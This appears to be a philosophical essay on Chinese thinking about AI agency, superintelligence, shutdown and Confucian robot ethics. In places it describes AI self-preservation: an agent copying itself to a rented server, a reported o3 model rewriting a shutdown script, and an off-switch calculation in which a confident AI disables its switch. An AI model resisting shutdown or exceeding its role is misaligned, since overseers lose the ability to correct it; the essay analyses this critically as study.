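Yang and Li Kaiyang give the clearest explanation of the technical break between tools and agents. A tool mainly responds to the user's input, whereas an agent may change its route halfway through a task and set itself subgoals. People who judge an agent by the standards for tools will make systematic mistakes about who is responsible and what the system should be permitted to do.

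The rupture also matters to Marxists. *Intelligent Enhancement Tools and the construction of New Production Relations* (Yang, 2025) argues that the relations of production remain relations between people as long as AI is mainly a tool, but change if AI exists as an agent. The argument that AI cannot be a moral subject because it stands outside those relations would then need revision. Liu Fangxi would not accept this, because he regards machine intelligence as an automated form of society's own intelligence.

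Yang draws on Tobias Rees, who runs a studio for philosophy, art and technology, to explain the philosophical rupture. In an interview, *人工智能是一个哲学大事件* (2025), Rees says that AI upsets the basic modern assumption that living, thinking humans are clearly distinct from closed, lifeless machines. Yang applies this to the theory of knowledge, which traditionally lists perception, memory, induction and testimony as the sources of people's knowledge about the world. He says a model has no real memory, only stored and encoded information. It still supplies knowledge, some of it new and useful and some invented.

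Yang concludes from the missing memory that a model is a different kind of knower, though one could also conclude that it is no more a knower than a telescope is. Its experience consists at first of human data, but he expects machines to learn from the physical world and even from other species, which would give them knowledge based on no human experience. If a system trained on dolphin clicks advised a harbour master to close the port, he could not check its reasons against anything he had heard or felt, whether or not the system counted as a knower.

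### A robot looks for a hammer

Yang's main evidence that machines are becoming subjects is RT-2, a robot control system from Google DeepMind. Its developers took a model that connected pictures and language and trained it further on records of robots' movements and picture-and-language tasks from the internet. The robot could then handle unfamiliar objects and pick out the smallest object in a group. It could also put things on a particular number or icon, although its robot training data contained no such commands. When the developers added chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, the robot could work out which object would serve as a makeshift hammer.

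Yang sees a degree of subjectivity in how the robot interprets commands and chooses a hammer. He also thinks the research shows a path to machine consciousness, because the robot acquired abilities that nobody had directly trained into it.

The evidence does not support this much. The robot chose how to drive in the nail, but a person wanted it driven in. The tasks Yang describes did not test whether the robot was aware of itself or could answer for its choice, and Yang himself says that recognising general AI as a subject requires at least recognising that it has some form of consciousness. *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思* argues that predictions of AI overtaking humanity mistake the automatic working of a machine for the autonomy of a human mind, an objection that also applies well to the robot.

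Yang's choice of words makes the step from tool to subject look smaller than it is. In the Chinese abstract, the technical rupture leads from a tool to a *zhinengti*, an AI agent. In the body of the article, he describes the rupture's essence as 从工具到主体的变革, a transformation from tool to *zhuti*, or subject. The English abstract translates both words as "agent", which obscures the difference. RT-2 is good evidence for the change from tool to agent, but Yang doesn't give the argument needed to support a change from tool to subject.

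A middle category might suit the robot better than a sharp division. Wei Yidong 魏屹东, in *人工智能发展如何抉择* (2025), proposes a category between machines without minds and machines with them, for systems in an "as if minded" state. Yang makes some use of the similar idea of a quasi-subject, but only for general AI, and he describes it as a compromise among scientists.

Yang could reply that all this demands too much of the article, which he describes in its conclusion as a speculative philosophical analysis based on future possibilities. He says he does not aim to prove that general AI or superintelligence is possible, only to show why a future that seems distant or even fictional matters to philosophy now. This aim excuses him from showing how superintelligence would come about, which he admits is unclear, but it does not excuse his claims about RT-2, which already exists. Calling the analysis speculative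 is also in tension with his insistence, a few pages earlier, that superintelligence is a real object, not a product of the imagination or a projection of human anxiety.

Even the more modest conclusion is enough to raise concerns about control, because a robot that can recognize any object as a possible hammer may pick up the one its owner least wants to lose.

### Switching it off

Yang says the "shutdown effect" (关机效应) appears only when AI exists as a new agent and an Other. Tools have no such effect, just as people who replace a broken kettle don't owe the old one an explanation. An AI that is an agent and an Other could react in three ways.

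- It might be afraid and freeze, waiting for people to switch it off.
- It might copy itself or find some other way to continue.
- It might try to talk people out of their decision.

Only the first reaction requires a feeling, and that reaction causes the operator no trouble. The landlord's agent from the discussion of Marxism copied itself without feeling fear. It could also have tried to persuade the engineers by sending them a chart showing how far complaints had fallen.

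The effect also seems to appear earlier than Yang expects. According to *Will AI Develop Selfhood and Disobedience?*, a post in the tedp newsletter, the research group Palisade found that OpenAI's o3 model rewrote a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials, and still disobeyed 7% of the time when told to allow the shutdown. People used o3 as a tool, and it was far from superintelligent. So Yang's thought experiment, like Qin's test with the robot forest ranger, works better as a practical check for self-protection than as a sign of a new kind of being.

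Yang proposes that a superintelligence should switch itself off when people ask. He prefers this to Zhao's self-destruct program, which he expects to fail. His proposal depends on replacing the idea that humans are at the centre with the idea that humans are the purpose AI serves. An AI that took humanity as its highest purpose could sacrifice itself for that purpose, as people sometimes do.

He does not explain how to build such a machine, but a simple calculation shows that the idea is not absurd. Computer scientists study this kind of reasoning as the "off-switch game". Suppose an AI system runs a city's water supply and plans to drain a reservoir for repairs. Its only goal is the good of the residents. It estimates a 70% chance that the plan will help them, an outcome it values at 10, and a 30% chance that the plan will harm them, an outcome it values at −30. It expects that the engineers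 know whether the plan will help or harm, and that they will switch the system off if the plan is harmful.

- Disable the switch and go ahead: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2
- Leave the switch to the engineers: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

The system leaves the switch alone because the engineers know something it doesn't. Now suppose it is 99% sure the plan will help, and thinks the engineers make the wrong decision one time in ten.

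- Disable the switch and go ahead: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6
- Leave the switch to the engineers: 0.99 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.1 × 30 = 8.88

This time the system disables the switch for the residents' sake. The numbers are invented, but a superintelligence would often be in this position, since by definition it knows more than the engineers. Devotion to human ends therefore does not guarantee that a system would let people shut it down. It would also have to value people's right to decide, even when it was sure they were wrong.

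There is also a moral difficulty, similar to the one with Sun and Wang's expiry dates. Yang wants humans and superintelligence to sign a contract, but a subject that had to die on request would not be an equal party to it.

### The intelligent contract

In the 2025 article, Yang does little more than outline the "intelligent contract" (智能契约). He argues that people and machines could agree on one because they are not by nature harmful to each other and each develops better through dealing with the other. He offers the contract as an alternative to a proposal by Geoffrey Hinton, who wants to give superintelligence a maternal instinct because he thinks people will not be able to control it.

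Neither reason would satisfy someone who worries about loss of control, because the stronger party may stop needing the weaker one, as farmers stopped needing horses. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in traditional contracts. They say states formed a basic order under the pressure of scarcity and disaster, and a state leaves once it is strong enough. They call this kind of order a negative contract and want a positive one that aims at a good life, but a superintelligence could also leave a positive contract.

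Their 2026 report adds machinery. An AI system would watch for "moral friction", meaning situations that its existing rules do not cover. For every word or other unit it processes, it would compare its own prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicted that unit, with the loss of a reference model. It would stop and ask for help when the accumulated difference passed a threshold τ:

Σ (own loss − reference loss) > τ

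For example, let the loss be −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability a model gave to the word that came next. If the system gave each word a probability of 1/8 and the reference model gave it 1/2, the losses are 3 and 1, so each word adds 2. With a threshold of 15, the system would stop at the eighth word.

This method measures surprise rather than moral difficulty, so it could miss a letter that uses familiar phrases to cheat a pensioner out of her savings, and flag a harmless poem in a rare dialect. Yang and colleagues set a target of catching at least 90% of value conflicts but report no trial of the method.

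When two rules contradict each other, the system would suspend its decision and label the conflict "both true and false", so that it could not derive nonsense from the contradiction. A committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public would then make the final ruling, which the system would adopt as a new rule. In one of the report's own examples, someone must break down a door to save a person, although property rights forbid it. A committee would be too slow to help if the room were on fire.

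The committee keeps humans in control, but another part of the report takes that control away by giving each superintelligence a vote equal to one human's when the parties revise the contract. Yang and colleagues reason that unequal votes would turn the contract into a command, and that commands rest on force, which humans would have less of. The two arrangements are compatible if the committee decides individual cases and the voters amend the contract, but then the voters could abolish the committee. Yang also expects that a superintelligence might copy itself, which could quickly give it a huge number of votes.

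The contract does give a clearer answer about responsibility. Yang and colleagues take from the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that people may blame those who break the expectations of a relationship. A contract would entitle the public to blame an AI system and the investors, developers and companies behind it. But people can already sue the companies without such a contract. The report discusses an American who killed himself in 2025 after becoming attached to Google's Gemini, and whose father then sued Google. Yang and colleagues themselves describe the AI in such a relationship as a system without consciousness or the capacity for responsibility.

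### The leap of existence

Yang thinks the word "upgrade" still suggests continuity, so for superintelligence he uses the phrase "leap of existence" (存在的飞跃). He takes it from the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who wrote about Abraham's willingness to sacrifice his son at God's command. People trust ordinary AI conditionally, using it without believing everything it tells them. But Yang writes that perhaps we can only trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God.

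Advice to trust a superintelligence unconditionally would destroy the case for controlling it. People ask a machine to shut down because they have seen something that makes them doubt it, but if they trust it unconditionally, nothing they see can count as a reason for doubt. Such trust is also incompatible with a contract, which has conditions by definition. Abraham was ready to carry out a terrible order, but he believed that God was good, and nobody has any such assurance about a superintelligence.

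The word "perhaps" allows a more sympathetic reading, in which Yang describes a predicament. Passengers have to trust the pilot because they cannot check what she is doing, but before boarding they could rely on her licence and the airline's safety record. If people will be unable to check a superintelligence once it exists, they have a strong reason to do all their checking beforehand, or not to build it. On this reading, the leap supports the argument about loss of control.

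Yang's other work is closer to the second reading, though not all of it is cautious. In *超级智能与存在论难题的破解* (2026), he suggests that superintelligence might solve problems of existence that humans cannot. In the 2025 article, he compares it to the god who arrives at the end of a Greek play to resolve a hopeless plot. But Yang and Li Kaiyang insist that people must be able to object to an AI system's decision, ask for a review or halt the process, and that no appeal to efficiency may override this.

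Yang and Li Kaiyang also tell a story that complements Abraham's. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, the White family wishes for money and receives it as compensation for their son's death. Yang and Li use the story to warn that technology can cause harm that nobody foresaw and that is out of all proportion to the wish. It is hard to see how someone who took this warning seriously could trust a superintelligence unconditionally.

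If the danger begins when a tool becomes an agent, an obvious remedy is to stop before that point. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "scientist AI", which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Yang (2025) notes in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* that people often consider this too idealistic. His team proposes an "ethicist AI" that would interpret the contract and call the parties together when it needs revision. That system would be an agent with considerable influence, so somebody would have to decide what to do when it resists being switched off.

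## The claim that Chinese traditions make AI less frightening

Zhao and Yang both think that superintelligence could end human existence. Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center in Beijing, believes such risks have caused much less panic in China than in the West. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist ideas help explain the difference.

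Song also edited *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a collection that grew out of workshops for AI scientists and philosophers. The Berggruen Institute's press release for the 2020 Chinese edition lists 17 contributors, at least seven of them current or former fellows of the institute. The English edition (Song, 2021) has nine chapters and an introduction.

### Three reasons for calm

Human-centred thinkers rank people above the rest of nature because of their reason, self-consciousness and subjectivity. Song says that none of the three Chinese traditions treats humans as supreme in the universe. In the *Book of Changes*, humans are grouped with heaven and earth and flourish only if they follow nature's laws. According to Laozi, the founder of Daoism, man takes his law from the earth, the earth from heaven, and heaven from the *dao*, or way. Buddhists regard humans as one kind of sentient being among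 many.

Song concludes that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature may require people to guide and sometimes suppress it. But Song also concludes that people have always lived with beings more capable than they are in some ways. Daoist teaching is full of immortals, and an AI could be just another super-being. Some Confucian and Daoist scholars have begun to think of AI as a possible companion or friend.

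In the same passage, Song mentions that many Chinese philosophers don't believe machines will become more intelligent than humans. That doubt is a reason for calm, but it has little to do with modesty about the human place in nature. If anything, it suggests a high opinion of human beings.

Song also thinks that Chinese culture accepts uncertainty and change unusually well. In the *Book of Changes*, reality is constant change, and Buddhists teach that everything people perceive is impermanent. She quotes Richard Wilhelm, a German missionary who translated the *Book of Changes*: "There is no situation without a way out." This attitude is helpful after a lost job or a fallen dynasty, but less so against the loss-of-control argument, which ends with harm that nobody can repair, such as human extinction.

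Finally, Song says that all three traditions tell people to start by improving themselves. Many Chinese philosophers therefore look for the fault in humans, who can't create morally sound AI unless they are ethically reflective and responsible. *Ideas for a Changing World* (Song 2025), the slides for a lecture in Tokyo, includes the question "Will humans love us back?" with a reference to hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals destroyed in Philadelphia in 2015. Looking for the fault in humans moves the worry from the machine to its makers but doesn't obviously reduce it, since there is still much to worry about if safe AI has to wait until people give up zero-sum competition and the pursuit of maximum wealth.

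### Chenyang Li on what would remain human

"The Artificial Intelligence Challenge and the End of Humanity", a chapter in the collection, takes the idea that humans are not special much further. The table of contents in *New Book*, a post on the blog Warp, Weft, and Way, lists Chenyang Li as the chapter's author. Li uses "end" to mean both a finish and a purpose.

Li thinks the human claim to be special will end, though the species itself may carry on. Copernicus argued that the earth was not the centre of the universe, Darwin that humans had the same kind of origin as other animals, and Freud that reason controlled only a small part of the mind. High intelligence still seemed to set people apart, but machines are now acquiring it too.

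Li tests two Confucian accounts of what makes humans different. Mencius said that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and that a being without this feeling was not human. Li replies that engineers can program a machine to stop when it detects suffering. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said that humans, unlike animals, can form communities. Li replies that military robots can coordinate their actions. The first reply is inadequate because a machine can stop without feeling compassion, as lift doors do when they meet a hand.

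Li concludes that humans probably have no essence. They would still differ from machines, as they differ from cats, but no single feature would set them apart from everything else. Di Toro points out that this position is not technophobic. Li thinks people may well merge with AI, and that Daoists are readier than most philosophers to accept that future.

Li has to answer a Daoist objection to technology. In the *Zhuangzi*, a gardener waters his plot with a jar that he fills at a well. A disciple of Confucius tells him about a machine that can irrigate a hundred plots a day. The gardener already knows about such machines but would be ashamed to use one, because he thinks people with ingenious devices develop ingenious minds and lose their simplicity. Li agrees that technology changes people irreversibly, and he calls this alienation. But he thinks it is regrettable only if simplicity was essential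 to being human, so he recommends celebrating the change. A Marxist would object that the weavers at the power loom had something to regret whether or not humans have an essence, because they had lost control of their working day.

Li again gives humans a privileged position when he discusses the purpose of AI. He wants AI systems to have the benefit of humanity as their primary goal and to follow rules based on that goal. He takes from Mencius the idea of a "heart", which in a machine would be an overriding principle against hurting anyone. He takes the rules from Xunzi, who thought people become moral by learning society's norms. A machine could also act for its own benefit, as long as humanity's benefit came first.

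Li thinks Confucians can include AI in the moral world without treating it as an equal. They teach "graded love", which means affection for family, humaneness towards people in general and care for things. Li would move some AI systems up from things towards people. He mentions an American officer who stopped a test of a mine-clearing robot, calling it inhumane, because the robot kept crawling as it lost its legs one by one.

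This programme is very human-centred, although Li has just argued that humans are nothing special. It also assumes that people will stay in control. Li does not ask, as Zhao would, whether a powerful machine would keep the heart that people had installed. He says that machines built on Xunzi's model alone would pursue whatever goals they were assigned, a description that also fits the landlord's agent.

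### Confucian alarm about the family

Song also says that many Chinese philosophers fear for human autonomy and free will, and that Confucian scholars "seem to be the most alarmed". Confucianism rests on bloodlines and family norms, so AI and robots threaten its foundation when they enter family life and elder care.

Suppose a son buys a robot that washes his father, reminds him to take his pills and listens to his stories. The father may get better care than before, but the son no longer does the things that make him a good son in Confucian terms. *Too Perfect to Be Like a Human?*, an article on emotional AI in health care, warns that such robots may reduce relatives' sense of responsibility for the old. Elder, in *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots*, is more hopeful and thinks robots could also protect emotional ties within a family.

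Gan Chunsong, another contributor to the collection, has similar fears about learning. According to Di Toro, Gan thinks pupils learn how to live in society through their relationship with a teacher, including its joys and frustrations. Gan thinks education loses this social function if an AI system takes over the teaching.

Confucians have also argued about companion robots, including sex robots. *Would Confucianism Support Companion Robots?* (Qiu and Cheng, 2025) describes a defence by Fang Xudong, who appealed to the old ideal of "wifely virtue", which he took to be gentleness, obedience and loyalty. He argued that a programmer can give a robot all three, and that no woman has to serve anyone because the robot is a thing.

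Qiu and Cheng answer that early Confucians expected husbands to respect their wives. They also think the robot's owner has to deceive himself, believing that it returns his feelings while knowing that it is a machine he bought. Chen Ming, another critic, objects that a robot cannot have children, and appeals to *shengsheng*, the idea from which Zhao derives his ban on dangerous technology. The birth rate is also a practical worry. Chinese couples registered 6.1 million marriages in 2024, a fifth fewer than the year before.

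In all these cases the machine could work perfectly. Fang's robot troubles his critics partly because it always obeys. Song can consistently say both that Confucians are the most alarmed and that China has panicked less about existential risk, because these Confucians are alarmed about something else. But their alarm makes it harder to say that Chinese traditions calm people in general. Confucianism seems to make its followers more sensitive to the danger of handing family duties over to machines, which resembles gradual loss of control.

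### Three claims that need different evidence

Song's thesis contains three claims:

1. Chinese traditions contain these ideas.
2. Chinese scholars hold them today.
3. The ideas make people in China less afraid of AI.

Old texts can settle whether the traditions contain the ideas, but the traditions also contain some opposite ones. Cline, in *Early Ecological Ethics*, supports Song, saying that Daoist and Confucian philosophers of Aristotle's time took a radically different position from his claim that nature made all things for the sake of man. Moeller (2023), in *Early Confucian “Human Supremacy” and Its Daoist Critique*, disagrees about the Confucians. In Moeller's reading, Mencius and Xunzi inferred from human superiority that people ought to dominate and domesticate other creatures, and the *Zhuangzi* attacks them for it. Loi (2026), in *Are AI Robots Human?*, also finds Mencius and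 Xunzi human-centred in how they named and classified things.

Xunzi called humans the most precious things under heaven, which ranks them above everything else on earth. Song could point out that humans are still under heaven and therefore not supreme in the universe, but people who worry about AI are concerned with how humans rank beside other things on earth, not beside heaven.

Early Chinese writing about machines was not always reassuring either. Urbanomic's *Fleeting Forces and Clever Machinations*, the introduction to a book on AI in China, describes tales of self-driving carriages and mechanical birds that spied on enemies, dating from the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). These tales provoked worries about "destruction beyond human control".

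The institute chose the contributors to *Intelligence and Wisdom*, so the volume can't show what Chinese scholars in general believe today. Even these contributors disagree. Li and Yao Zhongqiu fit Song's description fairly well, but Zhao, whose chapter appears in the same volume, clearly does not. Song credits Yao with the first analysis of AI in terms of "universal camaraderie", the idea that all things are people's companions. Song herself now classes AI systems as *wu* (物), a word for things of every kind, and calls them "active" things that can learn and make decisions.

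Many of the Chinese authors least worried about AI are Marxists, and they are calm for the opposite reason. Yuan, for instance, makes the strongly human-centred argument that AI cannot rule humanity because only humans engage in practice.

The causal claim is the hardest to establish. It requires evidence that people in China are less afraid of AI, and that those who hold the traditional ideas are calmer than similar people who do not. Suppose, for illustration, that pollsters interview 100 older people who did well out of China's economic growth and 100 young people who are looking for work. 80 of the older people and 20 of the young ones believe that humans are just one kind of being among many. Whether or not they hold this belief, 70% of the older people and 30% of the young ones are calm about AI. Overall, 62% of believers and 38% of non-believers would be calm, but only because more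 of the believers are in the older, better-off group.

- Of the 100 believers, 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 = 62 are calm.
- Of the 100 others, 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 are calm.

The belief appears to calm people although it has no effect. The pollsters would notice this only if they looked at each age group separately.

Song also says that human-centredness is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. If she is right, many people there do not hold the first of the ideas that she thinks have calmed them.

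### What the surveys measure

Recent surveys measure simpler things. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses Ipsos polls conducted in 30 countries in 2025. Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026) has newer results, and GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026) treats AI as one of several possible global problems. Jamestown Foundation's *Survey*, which covers elite Chinese students in 2024, comes closest to Song's subject.

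| Source | What people gave their opinion on | Result for China |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | whether AI products make them excited or nervous | among the most excited countries, with fewer than half nervous |
| Ipsos | whether more use of AI will improve the economy | 77% expected an improvement |
| GlobeScan | how serious a problem AI is | much less concern than among young Americans |
| Jamestown Foundation | the most likely causes of human extinction | misaligned AI came last, behind nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics |

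Enthusiasm for AI products is weak evidence of how people view existential risk, since someone who likes a translation app may still think that superintelligence would be a catastrophe. In the version of the *Survey* on the Effective Altruism Forum, existential risk came third among the students' worries about AI, after surveillance and misinformation and ahead of inequality. About 61% thought that AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated. One of the *Survey*'s authors said in a discussion on the Alignment Forum that Chinese respondents consistently report less concern than Westerners, but conceded that wording sometimes explains the gap and that there is much less data from China.

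Expert opinion may also have changed since Song wrote. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that Chinese interest in AI safety spread from a small group of scientists in the late 2010s to a network with international connections and its own national body.

A rival explanation traces the public's enthusiasm for AI to the 1990s. According to Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs by the end of 1999, while other people grew rich very quickly. The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the resulting attitude a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush to join every new trend because they expect no second chance. Earlier trends included English and coding, and AI is the latest. Asterisk cites figures of 95% of respondents willing to accept AI and 49% who believed it would replace jobs. People who say AI is beneficial may be excited about it, or may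 fear what will happen to those who fail to learn it.

The cultural explanation doesn't fit other countries neatly. Stanford HAI found similar optimism in Thailand, which is mostly Buddhist, and in Indonesia and Malaysia, which are mostly Muslim. Japan has long Buddhist and Confucian traditions, but Ipsos found low levels of both nervousness and excitement there. The low nervousness fits Song's thesis, but the openness to change she describes should produce more excitement.

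### Whether "Chinese tradition" explains anything

"Chinese tradition" may be too broad to explain anyone's attitude to AI. Daoism alone has immortals, who make superior beings seem familiar, but also a gardener who refuses to use a machine. If polls had found that people in China feared AI, a writer could have used the gardener to explain it. Song also leaves out the Mohists and the Legalists, two schools that have sections in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Ethics*. The Mohists sided with artisans against the Confucian ideal of transmitting old knowledge without creating anything new.

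The ideas Song cites are roughly two thousand years old or older, so they also can't explain a recent change in Chinese opinion. Stanford HAI reports that the share of people in China who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products rose by nine percentage points between 2022 and 2025.

Song herself has doubted that philosophy had much influence on technology in the past. The Berggruen Institute's *AI Narratives* describes a talk in which a Professor Zhang argued that philosophers' disdain for technology did not hold it back effectively under the Han, Tang and later dynasties. Song summarized that the philosophies of ancient China did not seem to inhibit its technologies. It isn't obvious why philosophical acceptance of technology should have a large effect on the public now if philosophers' disapproval had so little effect on inventors.

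An excerpt in Big Think (2025) from the book that Urbanomic published calls attitudes to AI inside and outside China "ambivalent and contradictory". It warns that talk of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can easily serve business interests and geopolitical ambitions. The idea could still be true even if it serves those interests. Asia Times' *China's cultural advantage in the AI age* (2025) is a popular example of such talk, though it includes the view of a sceptic, William Kelly, who expects East Asia to face the same spiritual void as the West when compulsory work ends.

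Song's best reply to her critics is that she claims less than they suppose. She writes "probably", "likely" and "perhaps", and she never says that tradition is the only cause. A tradition can influence people by giving them stories, without affecting everyone in the same way. An American who hears about superintelligence may think first of the Terminator. Someone who grew up with *Journey to the West* can also think of a dangerous monkey who became a Buddha. Each story makes one outcome easier to imagine, but neither determines whether a person is frightened or calm.

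Researchers could test this weaker claim. They could give one group of Chinese readers a passage about all things being companions, another the story of the gardener, and a third nothing, and then ask everyone how likely people are to lose control of AI. If the three groups give similar answers, the two texts probably don't matter much.

Chinese traditions may be valuable even if they have not made AI less frightening. *AI Ethics Beyond the Anglo-Analytic Approach* (2023), for example, treats classical Chinese philosophy as a source of tools for AI ethics.

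The subtitle of Song's essay makes a narrower claim, that these traditions help explain why "some Chinese philosophers" are less alarmed than Western ones. This is easier to defend, because philosophers publish their reasons, and Li's come partly from the *Zhuangzi* and Mencius. But Li is calm about people losing a special status, which could happen even if they could still switch off every machine they own.

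## Confucian proposals for machines with roles and duties

Chenyang Li proposes giving machines a Confucian "heart". Other philosophers have worked out in more detail what Confucian ethics would require of a machine at work, and they disagree about whether the machine should be a moral agent.

JeeLoo Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, turns virtues from the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius, into rules for robots. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2019), in *Confucian Robot Ethics*, derive a robot's duties from its relationships with people. Tae Wan Kim and Alan Strudler argue that robots should have rites instead of rights. Daniel Bell and Wang Pei argue in *Just Hierarchy* (2020) that humans should be masters and machines their slaves.

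The first three proposals come from the United States, where Liu works at California State University, Fullerton, and Zhu at Virginia Tech. Only the fourth has a clear link to mainland China. IAI, a philosophy website, lists Wang as an assistant professor at Fudan University's China Institute, and Bell also writes from China. The proposals are therefore better evidence of how Confucian ideas can apply to machines than of what philosophers in China think.

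### Agent, teammate or slave

| Proposal | Is the machine an agent? | What fixes its duties? | Who may correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | yes, an artificial moral agent | its assigned role, then other virtues | by implication, its designers |
| Zhu and colleagues | in part, through the roles it plays | its relationship with each person | depends on the relationship |
| Kim and Strudler | yes, once it can take part in rites | the purpose of the team it belongs to | any member of the team |
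| Bell and Wang | no, it is a tool | the duties that its users owe one another | its owners and, above them, the state |

Liu accepts that robots lack inborn moral feelings but thinks they can still function as moral agents. They would follow seven rules.

1. Fulfil the assigned role first.
2. Do not do what people would hate most, if there is another option.
3. Be trustworthy.
4. Judge each situation flexibly.
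5. Be humble.
6. Respect the task and the people involved.
7. Help people who ask for help in becoming better, unless this conflicts with the first two rules, and refuse to help anyone do wrong.

Liu puts the role first partly because a general duty to prevent harm can leave a machine unable to act. In an experiment by Alan Winfield and colleagues, a robot had to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. It succeeded when one was in danger, but when two were, in almost half the trials it took so long to choose between them that both fell in. Under Liu's proposal, a robot's role would determine whether it had to intervene. If a runaway trolley were about to kill five people, a robot driver would divert it towards one person, but a robot passer-by would not pull the lever.

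Zhu and colleagues think designers should first decide what role a robot has in relation to the people around it. They suggest replacing the five basic Confucian relationships with owner and owned, supervisor and subordinate, adept and novice, teammates, and friends. They cite the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, who holds that in Confucianism humans become persons only by playing their roles well, and in principle a robot could too.

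Kim and Strudler compare rites to a ballet, which is beautiful only when all the dancers do their part. They concede that today's robots lack the mental and emotional capacities to take part in rites, but expect later ones to come close enough.

Bell and Wang borrow from Marx as well as Confucius. In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Bell (2026) explains that in Marx's ideal society machines do the necessary work and leave people free for creative work, while Confucians would use the free time for family and friends. Chen (2021), reviewing Bell and Wang's book, calls its general position "progressive conservatism" because it values equality but keeps some traditional hierarchies.

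### A son orders a lie

A son has bought a robot to look after his widowed mother. He promised to phone her on Sunday and forgot. On Monday he orders the robot to tell her that he phoned while she was asleep.

Liu's robot would probably refuse, because the lie would make it less trustworthy and help the son neglect his mother. But Liu avoids an absolute ban on lying, since a lie is sometimes the more virtuous choice. The first rule, loyalty to its role, also favours the lie if the son has given the robot the role of keeping his mother cheerful.

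The second rule depends on how engineers interpret it. Liu wants to program a scale of human preferences into the robot. Suppose the mother would rate learning that her son forgot at −3 and learning that the robot had lied at −8, and that she has a 10% chance of discovering the lie.

- Tell the truth: −3
- Lie: 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 on average, but −8 at worst

With these invented numbers, a robot that minimises average displeasure would lie, while one that avoids the worst outcome would tell the truth. Liu's wording fits the second reading better. The robot could also say nothing unless the mother asked, which would fit Liu's general preference for inaction when every option does some harm.

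Zhu and colleagues say the answer depends on the robot's relationship to the son. A friend has a duty to remonstrate, so a robot friend might ask him whether a good son would say that. A robot subordinate might object less bluntly. But the robot also has a relationship with the mother, and Zhu (2023) says in *Just Hierarchy and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that a companion robot owes more to the person it looks after than to others.

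Roles don't always settle such conflicts. Zhu, Williams and Wen (2021), in *Role-based Morality, Ethical Pluralism, and Morally Capable Robots*, discuss a robot carer whose patient refuses to take her medicine. Its role requires it both to improve her health and to respect her choices. They conclude that it needs moral principles more basic than its role, and they cite Bell, who thinks the same about human roles.

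Kim and Strudler would ask what the mother, the son and the robot are trying to achieve together. If the aim is a good life for the family, the lie works against it, and anyone on the team may object. They compare this to basketball, where every player can complain when a teammate fails to pass the ball. The comparison seems to miss that the mother, as the person deceived, has a complaint that the robot and the son do not share. A right not to be deceived would explain why, and Kim and Strudler themselves fall back on rights outside close, team-like communities.

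Bell and Wang treat the robot as a tool, so it has no conscience that could make it refuse to lie. The son is responsible for the lie, and perhaps the manufacturer is too, for selling a machine that tells it. Bell and Wang ask whether such robots help people meet their obligations. They support technology that gives children more time to care for their parents, but would restrict a cute robot that did all the caring and convinced the parents that it felt affection for them. They would probably also restrict a robot that covers for an absent son. Bell suggests that designers could make care robots ugly to discourage emotional attachment, and the mother might also be slower to believe an ugly robot.

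### Experiments with role-based speech

Zhu and colleagues have begun testing how people respond when a robot refuses an improper order by appealing to its role. In their example, someone asks a robot instructor to do something that would be cheating or make cheating easier. The robot can draw attention to a rule by asking whether that would be cheating, or to its role by asking whether a good instructor would do it.

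In the preliminary results, people thought the robot fulfilled its role better when it mentioned that role. Zhu and colleagues found no evidence that this made people more mindful or more inclined to examine themselves, the effects a Confucian would most hope for. They suspect that culture, context or timing may have hidden such effects. They give neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference, so the result is only suggestive.

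They also distinguish questions from rebukes. A question may encourage reflection, while telling someone he is a bad friend may show more emotional commitment and provoke a stronger response. *Robots, Rebukes, and Relationships* notes that experiments with educational technology suggest a different and perhaps opposing account of the role of shame in people's development, and looks to Confucian writing on shame to explain both.

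In the positive result, the robot seemed better at its role because of how it spoke. The drawback is that people may trust such a robot more without having better reason to.

### A minister who accepts dismissal

Role ethics offers a good model for an AI system that people may need to switch off. Liu mentions Ziwen, who became prime minister three times without showing joy and lost the post three times without showing resentment. Each time he left, he told his successor about his policies, and Confucius called him loyal. An AI system that followed Ziwen's example would hand over its passwords and brief its replacement.

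A machine with a Confucian role could still object. Liu points out that a loyal minister counsels the ruler rather than obeying blindly. The *Analects* also advises children to remonstrate gently with their parents and to remain respectful if the parents do not listen. This combination of objection and respect is close to what AI safety researchers call corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction even when the system disagrees.

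A role also limits the means a system may use. Liu wants robots to have specific roles because AI could become very powerful, and cites Confucius's advice not to meddle in the business of a post one doesn't hold. The landlord's agent in the discussion of Marxism copied itself to a rented server to keep repair complaints down. A repairs clerk's job doesn't include running a server, so an agent loyal to that role, and not just to the goal of reducing complaints, would not have copied itself.

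But a system may perform a role without being disposed to keep it. Suppose that a ruler is 90% sure his minister is loyal. A loyal minister will serve well for ten years, but so will a disloyal one who is waiting for his chance. After ten years of good service, the ruler should still be only 90% sure. He would learn more from a surprise dismissal. If half of all disloyal ministers would resist it and this one leaves quietly, the chance that he is loyal rises to

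0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 95%

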